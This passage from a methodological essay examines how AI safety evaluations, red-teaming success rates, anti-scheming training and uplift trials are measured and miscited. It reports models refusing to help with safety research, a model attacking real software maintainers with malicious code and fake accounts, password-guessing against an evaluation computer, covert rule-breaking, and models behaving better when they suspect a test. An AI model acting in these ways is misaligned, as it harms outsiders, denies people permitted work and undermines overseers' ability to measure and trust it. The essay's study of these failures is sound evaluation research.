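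The choice of judge has also changed which of two real models appears safer. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a judge based on fixed rules, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT.

False alarms inflate the measured success rate more when the attacker gets more tries. If a model never gives a forbidden reply but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 1% after one try, about 10% after ten and 87% after 200, assuming the errors are independent. Studies that allow many tries therefore need a very reliable judge. Anthropic's browser test uses a program to check whether the attack took effect, which should cause fewer false alarms than asking a model to judge the text.

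### From a success rate to an effect

*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), an earlier version of the work, concluded that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper allows a comparison if the two estimands are comparable and the rates measure them accurately. The later position is more convincing because researchers can meet both conditions when they control the test themselves.

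A success rate describes one model under attack. It becomes evidence of a causal effect when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same, for example by running the same attacks with and without a safeguard, or before and after safety training. Anthropic used a with-and-without comparison to test probes that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the share of successful tries on Opus 5 from 90.9% to 18.2%, a fall of 73 percentage points. But the attacker still breached all 40 scenarios within 200 tries, so the probes had no effect on the share of scenarios breached within that limit.

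Which result matters depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Suppose that the operator notices each failed try with a probability of 10% and then shuts the attacker out. If p is the chance that a try succeeds, the attacker gets in before being noticed with probability

p ÷ [p + 0.1 × (1 − p)].

If p is the same in every scenario, the probes lower this probability by 30 percentage points, from 99% to 69%. The effect is 73 points for a single try and zero for 200 tries.

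The effect also varies between models. For Sonnet 5 with thinking, the same probes reduced the share of successful attempts only from 19.5% to 15.8%. Attackers who know about a safeguard may also change their methods to get around it, so a test that reuses old attacks can overstate the protection.

To estimate the effect of an attack method, researchers also need a control condition. Chu and colleagues compared 17 methods, allowing about 50 tries for each, with plain requests that got one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries on one of the same models, and 83% succeeded. The best method in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88%, though with a different judge. Most of its apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

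None of these comparisons measures uplift, which is the difference between what an attacker achieves with the model and without it. A model that gives out freely available information on every try has a success rate of 100% but may provide no uplift. Another might comply only once in a thousand tries and still give a patient attacker the one step they could not have worked out alone.

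## What do tests of safety training estimate?

In a test of safety training, the treatment is the training method, the outcome is how the model behaves on a prompt, and the researchers average the change over prompts they chose. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers could not rule out that part of this drop came from the model getting better at recognising tests. In other studies, a large improvement could come entirely from how researchers chose their prompts.

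### All prompts, or only those the model used to fail?

Let p₀(x) be the chance that the original model fails on prompt x, meaning that it does what the training is supposed to prevent. Let p₁(x) be the same chance for the trained model. The effect of the training on that prompt is p₁(x) − p₀(x), and its average depends on which prompts researchers include. Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts:

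| Prompts | Number | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to failure | 100 | 50% | 10% | −40 points |
| Others | 900 | 0% | 2% | +2 points |
| All | 1,000 | 5% | 2.8% | −2.2 points |

A developer needs the −40 to find out whether the training fixed a known problem. That figure is a CATE, because the original model's weaknesses existed before the training. If the developer instead wants to know whether the model now fails less often overall, the relevant figure is the −2.2, provided that the prompts resemble real use. Researchers who test only the 100 failure-prone prompts would miss the roughly 18 new failures among the other 900.

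### Regression to the mean

Researchers cannot observe p₀(x) directly. They see only whether the model failed when they ran it, so they can measure an improvement when none occurred.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing each prompt. Researchers run 1,000 prompts once, then rerun the 200 or so that failed on the same model. About 40 fail again, so failures have fallen by 80% without any training. This is regression to the mean, which could also have affected the lowest-rated agents in the Alibaba trial. If the researchers had trained the model between the two runs and halved its failure rate, only about 20 of the 200 prompts would have failed the second time, and the training would have seemed to remove 90% of failures when it removed half.

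The size of the error depends on how the failures are spread:

| How the original model fails | Failure rate on all prompts | Failure rate when researchers rerun the failed prompts | Apparent reduction without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time on every prompt | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 40% of the time on half the prompts, never on the rest | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Always on a fifth of the prompts, never on the rest | 20% | 100% | None |

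The rerun rate is the average of p₀(x)² divided by the average of p₀(x). Stricter selection does not solve the problem. If a model fails 10% of the time on half the prompts and 30% of the time on the rest, and researchers keep only the prompts it failed three times out of three, the rerun rate is still only 29%.

The remedy is to use the first runs only for choosing prompts, and then to run both the original and the trained model on them afresh. In the example where training halves the failure rate, the original model would fail about 40 of the 200 prompts and the trained model about 20, which gives the correct reduction of 50%. With one selection run per prompt, this comparison estimates

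average of p₀(x) × [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] ÷ average of p₀(x),

which is the effect on all prompts, weighted by how often the original model fails them.

Conversely, of the 800 prompts that passed in the first example, about 160 would fail on a second run. Someone who compared the two runs prompt by prompt would count 160 prompts as fixed and 160 as broken, although the model had not changed. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examines a related question: whether similarities between prompts can identify which of those with no failures in a few runs are likely to fail in a longer series.

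Testing a trained model on rewordings of a failed prompt has the same pitfall. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tested capability instead of safety, reports results on 136 families of four similar prompts, with six runs per prompt. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. If researchers found a failure, trained the model and then tested it on three rewordings, they would often see perfect results that the model would have achieved without the training.

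Chance does not explain all of these failures. In one family, 15 of 18 models failed the same version, on 78 of 108 runs in total, while the other three versions together had only 11 failures. A fresh baseline would therefore have shown a high failure rate on the exact prompt and a low one on the rewordings. Researchers need to run the original model on the same prompts they use to test the trained one.

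A recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of an added instruction in scenarios selected because the model had misbehaved in them. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's model in simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack outsiders, such as people who maintain public software. The model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 29% of all samples. The researchers then added a line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." They tested this line only in the 10 of the 100 scenarios where the model had misbehaved most in early testing. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

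An instruction is a different treatment from training, but the selection works the same way. Souly and colleagues improved the simulation after the early tests, so the 26 attacks appear to come from fresh runs, and regression to the mean probably explains little of the fall. The reduction of 44 percentage points is still specific to the 10 scenarios. It cannot be the average effect over all 100, because a rate of 29% cannot fall by 44 points. Souly and colleagues do not present it as that average, and they mention the subset in their abstract.

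### Effects on individual prompts

Training could also help on some prompts and do harm on others. Researchers saw such uneven effects in earlier work on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it runs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) found that the effect varied widely between prompts. For some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half the prompts. The study used the model's output probabilities to measure the shift in its preference between two answers, so luck in sampling replies could not explain the unevenness. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025) tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual samples.

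Such effects are harder to measure when the outcome is a sampled reply. If both models fail a prompt 20% of the time and researchers run each of them five times, the estimated effect on that prompt has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 5),

or about 25 percentage points. With 100 runs of each model, it is still nearly 6 points. Training that had exactly the same effect on every prompt would therefore seem to help on some and do harm on others. Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times, which is enough to estimate an average over many scenarios but not the effect on one.

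### Why one trained model is a single draw

Training depends partly on chance. Random numbers may determine the order of the training examples, or which replies the model generates and is rewarded for. Repeating the same method would produce a somewhat different model, perhaps with a different failure rate. Testing one trained model on more prompts gives a better estimate of how that model behaves, but it cannot show how much a retrained model would differ.

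Suppose that the effect of a method varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that measurements on individual prompts vary with a standard deviation of 30 points. If researchers train R models and test them on N different prompts in total, the standard error of the method's estimated effect is √(3²/R + 30²/N):

| Trained models | Prompts per model | Total prompts | Standard error |
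|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Testing a hundred times as many prompts barely reduces the error, while training five models halves it with no extra prompts. Researchers with one trained model cannot estimate the 3 points of variation between training runs, so an error margin based only on the prompts will be far too narrow for a claim about the method. That margin is adequate for a company deciding whether to release that particular model.

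Comparisons between successive releases give a worse estimate of a training method's effect, because a developer usually changes the data, the training and the model's capabilities together. The difference between two releases is the combined effect of all these changes.

### Fewer harmful answers, more needless refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. If researchers count both as errors and report one average, the mix of prompts can determine the result:

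| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 20% | 2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 20% |
| Error rate if 90% of prompts are harmful | 18.2% | 3.8% |
| Error rate if 50% of prompts are harmful | 11% | 11% |
| Error rate if 10% of prompts are harmful | 3.8% | 18.2% |

In every case, the training reduces harmful answers by 18 points and increases needless refusals by 18 points. A reader who saw only the error rate could conclude that the training was a great success, did nothing or was a serious mistake, depending on the mix of prompts. Even with a realistic mix, a single average gives a needless refusal the same weight as a harmful answer, which few people would accept for dangerous requests.

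UK AISI reports such outcomes separately. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with the research. In later tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 refused much less often, and that neither spontaneously attempted sabotage. However, when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6. A score for spontaneous sabotage alone would have shown neither the drop in refusals nor the increase in continued sabotage.

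### The OpenAI and Apollo Research study

The best-known test of training against deception is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which OpenAI and Apollo Research published in September 2025. The outcome was covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The treatment, deliberative alignment, taught models to reason about a set of written principles before acting, and these principles prohibited covert action.

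| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training | Effect | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | −12.6 points | 97% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | −8.4 points | 97% |

These rates are averages over 26 evaluations that differed considerably from the training tasks and together included more than 180 environments. The averages also include cases that the original models had passed, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain such a large fall. But the researchers designed the environments to give models an opportunity or a reason to act covertly, so the 13% does not measure how often o3 deceived its users in ordinary conversations.

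The similar results for o3 and o4-mini are some evidence that the method does not depend on one lucky training run. They don't show how much the results would vary if OpenAI repeated the training on o3, because the two models already differed before the training. Both models are now well behind the frontier.

### When a model recognises the test

The models often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be testing their alignment. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them. They therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the reduction in covert actions.

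If r is the share of tests that a model recognises, its measured failure rate is

r × (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it does not).

Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 15% when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured failure rate is 12.4%. Training that raised recognition to 80% and changed nothing else would lower the measured rate to 4.6%, a reduction of 63%. In real use, if the model never thought it was in a test, it would still fail 15% of the time.

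Comparing only the runs in which neither model mentions a test does not solve this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Training can also change which tests a model recognises, which creates the same problem as comparing only the people who finished a hacking challenge. If the trained model fails to recognise only the most mundane tests, where even the original rarely misbehaved, its rate of misbehaviour on unrecognised tests will be lower than the original's without any change in its behaviour. The relevant effect is on tests that neither version would recognise, but researchers do not know which tests those are.

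Models may behave worse if they believe their surroundings are simulated, because they may conclude that an attack will hurt nobody. GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified attacking outsiders this way, and Souly and colleagues think this reasoning may have driven some of the attacks they recorded. A failure rate from a simulation could therefore be too low because the model suspects a test of its alignment, or too high because it thinks the victims are not real.

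### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real outsiders during one of UK AISI's hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Seven models made 122 runs, 10 of which included actions outside the permitted scope, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5, which made 43 runs, was responsible for nine of the 10. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

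In October, AISI published replays of that run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers summarized the run up to the point just before the model submitted the code, and let the model continue from there. An AI system without internet access simulated the results of the model's actions. The researchers first replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas" for real people. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

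The clarifications changed the model's answers to questions much more than its actions. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The 16 clarifications therefore had an estimated effect of about zero on the rate of continued attacks, and adding the prohibition lowered that rate by an estimated 88 percentage points.

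These are effects in one scenario, which AISI chose because something had gone badly wrong in it. Fresh runs without the clarifications provided a new baseline, so regression to the mean is not a serious concern. The repeated runs also establish the model's behaviour at that point fairly precisely, since 25 attacks in 25 runs would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 86%. But they cannot show how clarifications would work in other scenarios, or earlier in this one. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

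The figures for Mythos 5 depend heavily on where the researchers started and what they counted:

| Setting | What counts | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's original tests | Any unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Replay of the worst run, with 16 clarifications | Continuing the attack, including preparations | 25 of 25 runs |
| The same replay, with "DO NOT ATTACK" added | Continuing the attack, including preparations | 3 of 25 runs |
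| 100 new simulated scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% of runs |

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested other models from the same starting point. Six of the seven models in their main comparison, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack even though they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. This is evidence about whether a model will continue an attack that Mythos 5 had planned, but not about how often the other models would have started one. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

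Anthropic's assessment also includes selected cases. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, and in six of them the model had repeatedly guessed the evaluation computer's password. That is 75% of the runs Anthropic examined, but 14% of all 43 runs if the model did not do this in any other run.

### Did better training make newer models safer?

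The 100 new scenarios are a better basis for comparing models, because AISI did not choose them from one model's worst run. The researchers also classified the reasons that models gave in their reasoning when they did not complete an attack:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
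| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two rates of zero probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it should not attack. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it reached its text length limit before the test ended in 153 of 200 runs.

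The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is the effect of replacing one release with the other in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that they cannot confidently credit the training, because newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Both explanations could be partly right, although XenoSpectrum presents this as a disagreement.

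Suppose that recognising the test explains the whole drop in attacks, so that Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised the test and otherwise behaved exactly like Mythos 5. If recognition was unrelated to how tempting a scenario was, Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs to bring the attack rate down to 0.3%. If it recognised the test mainly where Mythos 5 would have attacked, about 60% would have been enough. A rate of 99.5% seems unlikely, but 60% does not. Although Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

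## How are the results cited once they leave the paper?

People outside a research group usually meet a trial as a single number in a headline, a press release or a company blog. Six well-known results show what can change on the way:

- 26% more tasks completed by software developers
- about three fewer hours of email a week
- 19% more time on programming tasks
- novices "4.16× more accurate" at biology
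- novices "almost five times more likely" to write a workable virus protocol
- no significant effect on completing the laboratory steps for making a virus

Readers can mistake an effect on compliers (a LATE) for an effect on everyone, an average among recruited participants for an average in the world, or a statistically insignificant result for proof of no effect. The first two mistakes occur among these examples, and some accounts come close to the third. The researchers' own wording often made these mistakes easier to make. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common these mistakes are in the field.

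### From users to everyone with access

In their abstract, Cui and colleagues attribute the 26% increase to "developers using the AI tool". Walsh, in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, an article for MIT's business school, writes that "access to Copilot increased output" by 26%. Walsh keeps the comparison group and the outcome but reports an effect of use as an effect of access. Cui and colleagues estimate the effect of access at 4.7% in the two firms for which they report it. Walsh adds that only about 60% of developers had adopted the tool after a year. A reader who believed both of Walsh's figures would divide 26% by 0.6 and conclude that users' output rose by 43%.

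Strictly, Walsh mistakes a LATE for an intention-to-treat effect. Someone who mistook it for an average treatment effect would expect a 26% gain if every developer used Copilot. Cui and colleagues explain why that estimate could be too high or too low. The companies' encouragement may have persuaded people with a lot to gain, such as "junior developers who still read all incoming emails", or less active developers with little to gain.

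But Cui and colleagues also blur the distinction between access and use. They introduce their results on code quality by writing that "Copilot access increases the number of completed tasks". They also call their gains "similar to those reported by" Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose customer-support figure is an effect of access. Microsoft's page for the paper reports the result more faithfully than Walsh's article, because it reprints the abstract with the standard error.

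Walsh also reports gains of 27% to 39% for recent hires and junior developers, and 8% to 13% for senior ones, without mentioning that these figures come from Microsoft alone. Mert Demirer, one of the researchers, told Walsh that for experienced developers "we actually don't see much of an effect". The data are too noisy to show that the effect is small. The Microsoft estimate for all developers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the standard error for half of them would be about 18. An estimated gain of 10% would then be compatible with a true effect anywhere from a 25% loss to a 45% gain.

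The email result was cited more accurately. Marginal Revolution's blog post *AI and time allocation* quotes an early version of the abstract by Dillon and colleagues in full, including both the three hours saved by "workers who used the tool" and the intention-to-treat estimate of 1.4 hours. The blogger then asks readers to suppose that AI "saves each of us forty minutes a day". That is close to three hours over five working days, whereas 1.4 hours would be 17 minutes a day. As a claim about all workers, it would present a LATE as the average effect for everyone, but the blogger offers it only as a thought experiment.

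The early abstract was easy to misread. More than 90% of workers with access used Copilot at least once, so a reader could multiply three hours by 90% and expect an average saving of 2.7 hours, about twice the real figure. Dillon and colleagues note that if they counted everyone who ever tried the tool as a user, the effect of use would be close to the effect of access. Their May 2025 abstract avoids the ambiguity by specifying workers who used Copilot "in more than half of the sample weeks". The blog post still shows the older estimate.

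### From 16 developers to the economy

Becker and colleagues write in their abstract that "allowing AI actually increases completion time by 19%", and then that "AI tooling slowed developers down". The first phrase describes the effect of being allowed to use AI, but the second sounds like the effect of using it. They admit in a footnote that "slowdown" is a mild abuse of language, because the word refers to speed and they measured time.

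*Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026), a *Fortune* article first published in July 2025, rounds the figure to 20% in the headline but gives 19% in the text. The headline also specifies "one experiment", a useful caution. Rogelberg writes in one place that developers could choose to use AI and in another that METR asked them to use it.

The article makes more serious mistakes about who was studied. Rogelberg writes that the developers had "an average of five years of experience", but five years was their average time on the project they were working on. Most had been software engineers for over a decade. Rogelberg also describes the AI tools as "brand new" to them, although 93% had used tools like ChatGPT before and 44% had used Cursor, the main code editor in the experiment. The first mistake reappears when the economist Anders Humlum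 comments in the article on what AI can do for people with "five years of experience".

Rogelberg then claims that the results "contradict lofty promises about AI's ability to transform the economy", including a forecast of a 15% boost to US GDP by 2035. Results from sixteen developers using early-2025 tools cannot contradict that forecast. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results do not imply that AI is unhelpful in other economically relevant settings, or that future models would not speed up the same developers. Rogelberg does report that the researchers avoided sweeping claims and that the sample was small.

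METR's next experiment was exaggerated in the opposite direction. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, responds to posts claiming that the experiment had shown "an 18% productivity boost". The figure was an 18% reduction in task time among ten returning developers. It was not statistically significant, and a change in task time is not the same as a change in productivity.

Bowley is right that METR considered the data unreliable, but goes too far in writing that developers "won't work without it". Many developers refused to work without AI, but 57 agreed to do so whenever the random assignment required it, and METR collected data on more than 800 of their tasks. Bowley also leaves out METR's estimates, so readers cannot see that the data suggested a speedup but did not establish one.

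### When odds become chances

A later writer can copy a number exactly and still mislead readers. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' biology study describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, or about 3.4-fold. Scale AI, where several of the researchers work, repeats the mistake by reprinting the abstract on a summary page. The abstract doesn't label the figure as an odds ratio or give the two accuracy rates, so a journalist who read only the abstract could not have noticed the mistake.

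Zhang and colleagues also write in the same abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting information despite the models' safeguards. But in the results section, they write that these participants gave "no indication of difficulty", which could mean that the participants didn't mention the subject.

In a blog post about the study, Scale AI goes further and suggests that AI can sometimes approximate "years of study in biology" in hours. The post correctly reports that novices with AI beat experts on several sets of questions. But the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as having "ample time". Only ten novices answered these questions, too few to tell us much about how most novices would compare with experts.

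The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in the web edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts who used AI had "significantly higher odds" of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than people with only the internet. The odds ratio was 4.7, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's news report, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, gives the same result as "almost five times more likely". It keeps the non-experts and the comparison with the internet but presents a ratio of odds as a ratio of chances. The "almost five times" listed earlier among the trials by companies and governments is also a ratio of odds.

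The difference could be large, depending on how many people succeeded without AI, which AISI does not report:

| Success with the internet only | Success with AI, if the odds are 4.7 times as high | Success with AI, if the chance is 4.7 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 15% | 45% | 71% |
| 30% | 67% | Impossible (141%) |

Transformer also reports that AISI "tested the capability in a real-world wet lab", a laboratory where people handle biological materials. AISI describes laboratory checks only on "select protocols", to validate its scoring. These checks do not show that the novices could have carried out the procedures they wrote.

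Neither the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, nor AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* includes the 4.7 figure. The press release instead claims that non-experts with AI can now "succeed at lab work" that was once beyond them. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* repeats this claim almost word for word and attributes it to AISI's report.

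The claim is probably based on AISI's statement that, in its internal studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to AI. AISI does not report how often novices succeeded without AI, so readers cannot tell whether the novices needed it. In Active Site's trial, 55% of the control group grew human cells, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult without a mentor.

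AISI also reports that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, but this may be because people who ask more questions are more persistent. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between heavier use and success at cell culture. The government does tell readers that AISI's results come from controlled tests, not real-world use.

### How the null result travelled

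Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that they "observed no significant difference" in how many novices completed the core laboratory tasks. In their discussion, they phrase this as "did not improve completion". That sounds like evidence of no effect, though they immediately add that the low number of successes limits what the trial can show.

The news feature *Bio hazards* describes the main result accurately. It reports "no significant uplift", names the internet-only control group and states that only four people with AI and five without it succeeded. A reader might still take "significant" to mean "important", but these counts show how little data there was.

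Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. It puts the uplift for "the average novice" between 0.69 and 2.4 times, but doesn't explain that this range comes from the researchers' later statistical model. The interval from the observed successes is wider, from 0.24 to 2.62. The participants were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, who may not resemble the average novice elsewhere.

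Active Site concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". Whether that is right depends on if the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. The predicted gain of 15 percentage points is well above the trial's upper limit of 6.9, but the corresponding risk ratio of 2.25 lies inside both of the intervals above. The trial therefore provides evidence against the absolute gain that the forecasters expected, but not against the relative gain.

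### Which mistake is most common here?

The table shows what survived in the main later accounts:

| Result and later account | Population | Access or use | Comparison | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% more tasks, Walsh | Partly | Use became access | Kept | Kept |
| Three fewer email hours, Marginal Revolution | Kept | Both reported | Kept | Kept |
| 19% more time, Rogelberg | Experience misreported | Mixed | Kept | Rounded in the headline |
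| 4.16 times, Scale AI's reprint of the abstract | Kept | Access kept | Kept | Already wrong in the abstract |
| Odds 4.7 times as high, Transformer | Kept | Unclear | Kept | Odds became chances |
| No significant effect, *Bio hazards* | Kept | Access implied | Kept | Counts given |
| No significant effect, Active Site | Widened to "the average novice" | Access kept | Kept | Model's range not labelled |

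The most common of the three misreadings in this set is treating an average among recruited participants as a fact about a much wider group. Rogelberg extends such an average to the economy, Scale AI extends one to novices in general, and Active Site makes a milder version of the same mistake. Only Walsh clearly applies an effect on compliers to everyone with access. Demirer's remark and one sentence by Hong and colleagues come close to treating an insignificant result as no effect, but neither is an outright claim that AI did nothing. Errors of scale, which are not among the three misreadings, are also common.

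These counts do not give an error rate, partly because the numbers that become famous may be the easiest to exaggerate. Aronow and Carnegie found a related problem in political science, where only 2 of the 34 articles they reviewed identified their estimate as a LATE. That figure measures how researchers label their own results, not how other people cite them, and it may not carry over to AI trials.

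## Which effect does a safety decision need, and how can a study aim at it?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release would add. The average effect in one trial cannot answer this, because groups of attackers differ in size, in how much AI helps them and in how much damage they would do. For each group, let N be the number of attempts in a year, Δp the change that AI makes to an attempt's chance of success, and H the average harm from a success. Then

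expected added harm = the sum, over all groups, of N × Δp × H.

An uplift trial estimates Δp for one group. Here is an invented example with two groups:

| Group | Attempts | Gain from AI | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1 percentage points | 1 |
| Skilled actors | 20 | 10 percentage points | 2 |

A trial of novices alone would miss two of the three added successes. If a skilled actor's success does five times as much harm as a novice's, the trial would miss ten-elevenths of the added harm.

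The novices' gain is also too small for a realistic trial to detect. If AI raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI raises the skilled actors' rate from 10% to 20%, about 200 in each arm would be enough.

AI can also change how many attacks people attempt and whom they attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance of success), "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger or better-defended victims). Most uplift trials measure only efficacy, because everyone in them attempts the tasks the researchers set. Suppose AI raises the skilled actors' success rate from 5% to 15% and their attempts from 20 to 30. Expected successes rise by 3.5, from 1 to 4.5. If attempts had stayed at 20,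 they would have risen by only 2.

Risk models need a value for each of these factors. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how evidence such as a benchmark score should change each factor, starting from a world with little or no use of AI. A trial could replace some of these estimates, but only for people and conditions like those it studied. These conditions include the time limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes the chance of success depend on how long an attacker works, whereas a trial usually has one deadline, such as eight weeks in Active Site's laboratory trial or eight hours in RAND's hacking trial.

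### Whose success should researchers measure?

Researchers who favour testing realistic users can point out that novices far outnumber experts, so a small gain for each novice could add more harm in total than a large gain for each expert. Ordinary users also write poor prompts, lose patience and believe wrong answers. These failings limit what ordinary users could do with a newly released model, so a trial that removes them would overstate the immediate effect.

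*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually precise definition of non-expert users. In the study, led by researchers at Amazon, non-experts planned simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have completed a biology degree. This definition fits safety policies that refer to non-experts, but it excludes biology graduates, whom Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers.

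The study has two estimands. "Generative" uplift compares plans that people wrote with a model from the start with plans that other people wrote using only public tools. "Revisionist" uplift compares the plans one group wrote without the model on the first day with the same group's revisions using the model on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so revisionist uplift combines the model's help with the benefit of another day's work. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although some model-assisted plans in other domains received ratings equivalent to expert instruction.

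Others would rather test skilled users who get as much as possible out of the model. Some past attackers had scientific training, including members of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Ordinary users may also become more skilled with practice. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run uplift studies or were running one. One said that people often confuse how well users can perform a task with AI today and how well they would perform it with the same model after a few years of practice with AI. This practitioner thought that a safety decision often depends on the latter.

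Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, writes in an essay for METR that a trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how much participants can get out of it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image. Photographs might have helped the models find mistakes in the participants' laboratory work, though Righetti cautions that it is not yet clear whether uploading images helps.

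Suppose a model raises success by 10 percentage points in a trial. That may be all it can add, or it might be able to add 40, in which case practice alone could quadruple the uplift. Researchers can investigate this by giving some participants much more training in using AI. If the gain rises from 10 points to 25, the result for ordinary users is a poor guide to future uplift. The difference between what users gain and what the model could add matters less when an agent does nearly all the work, as in RAND's follow-up to its hacking trial.

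Tests of skilled users also have a weakness, because they show what a model can do when used skillfully but not how many attackers have that skill. A developer who applied the skilled actors' 10-percentage-point increase to all 1,020 attempts in the opening example would expect 102 added successes instead of 3.

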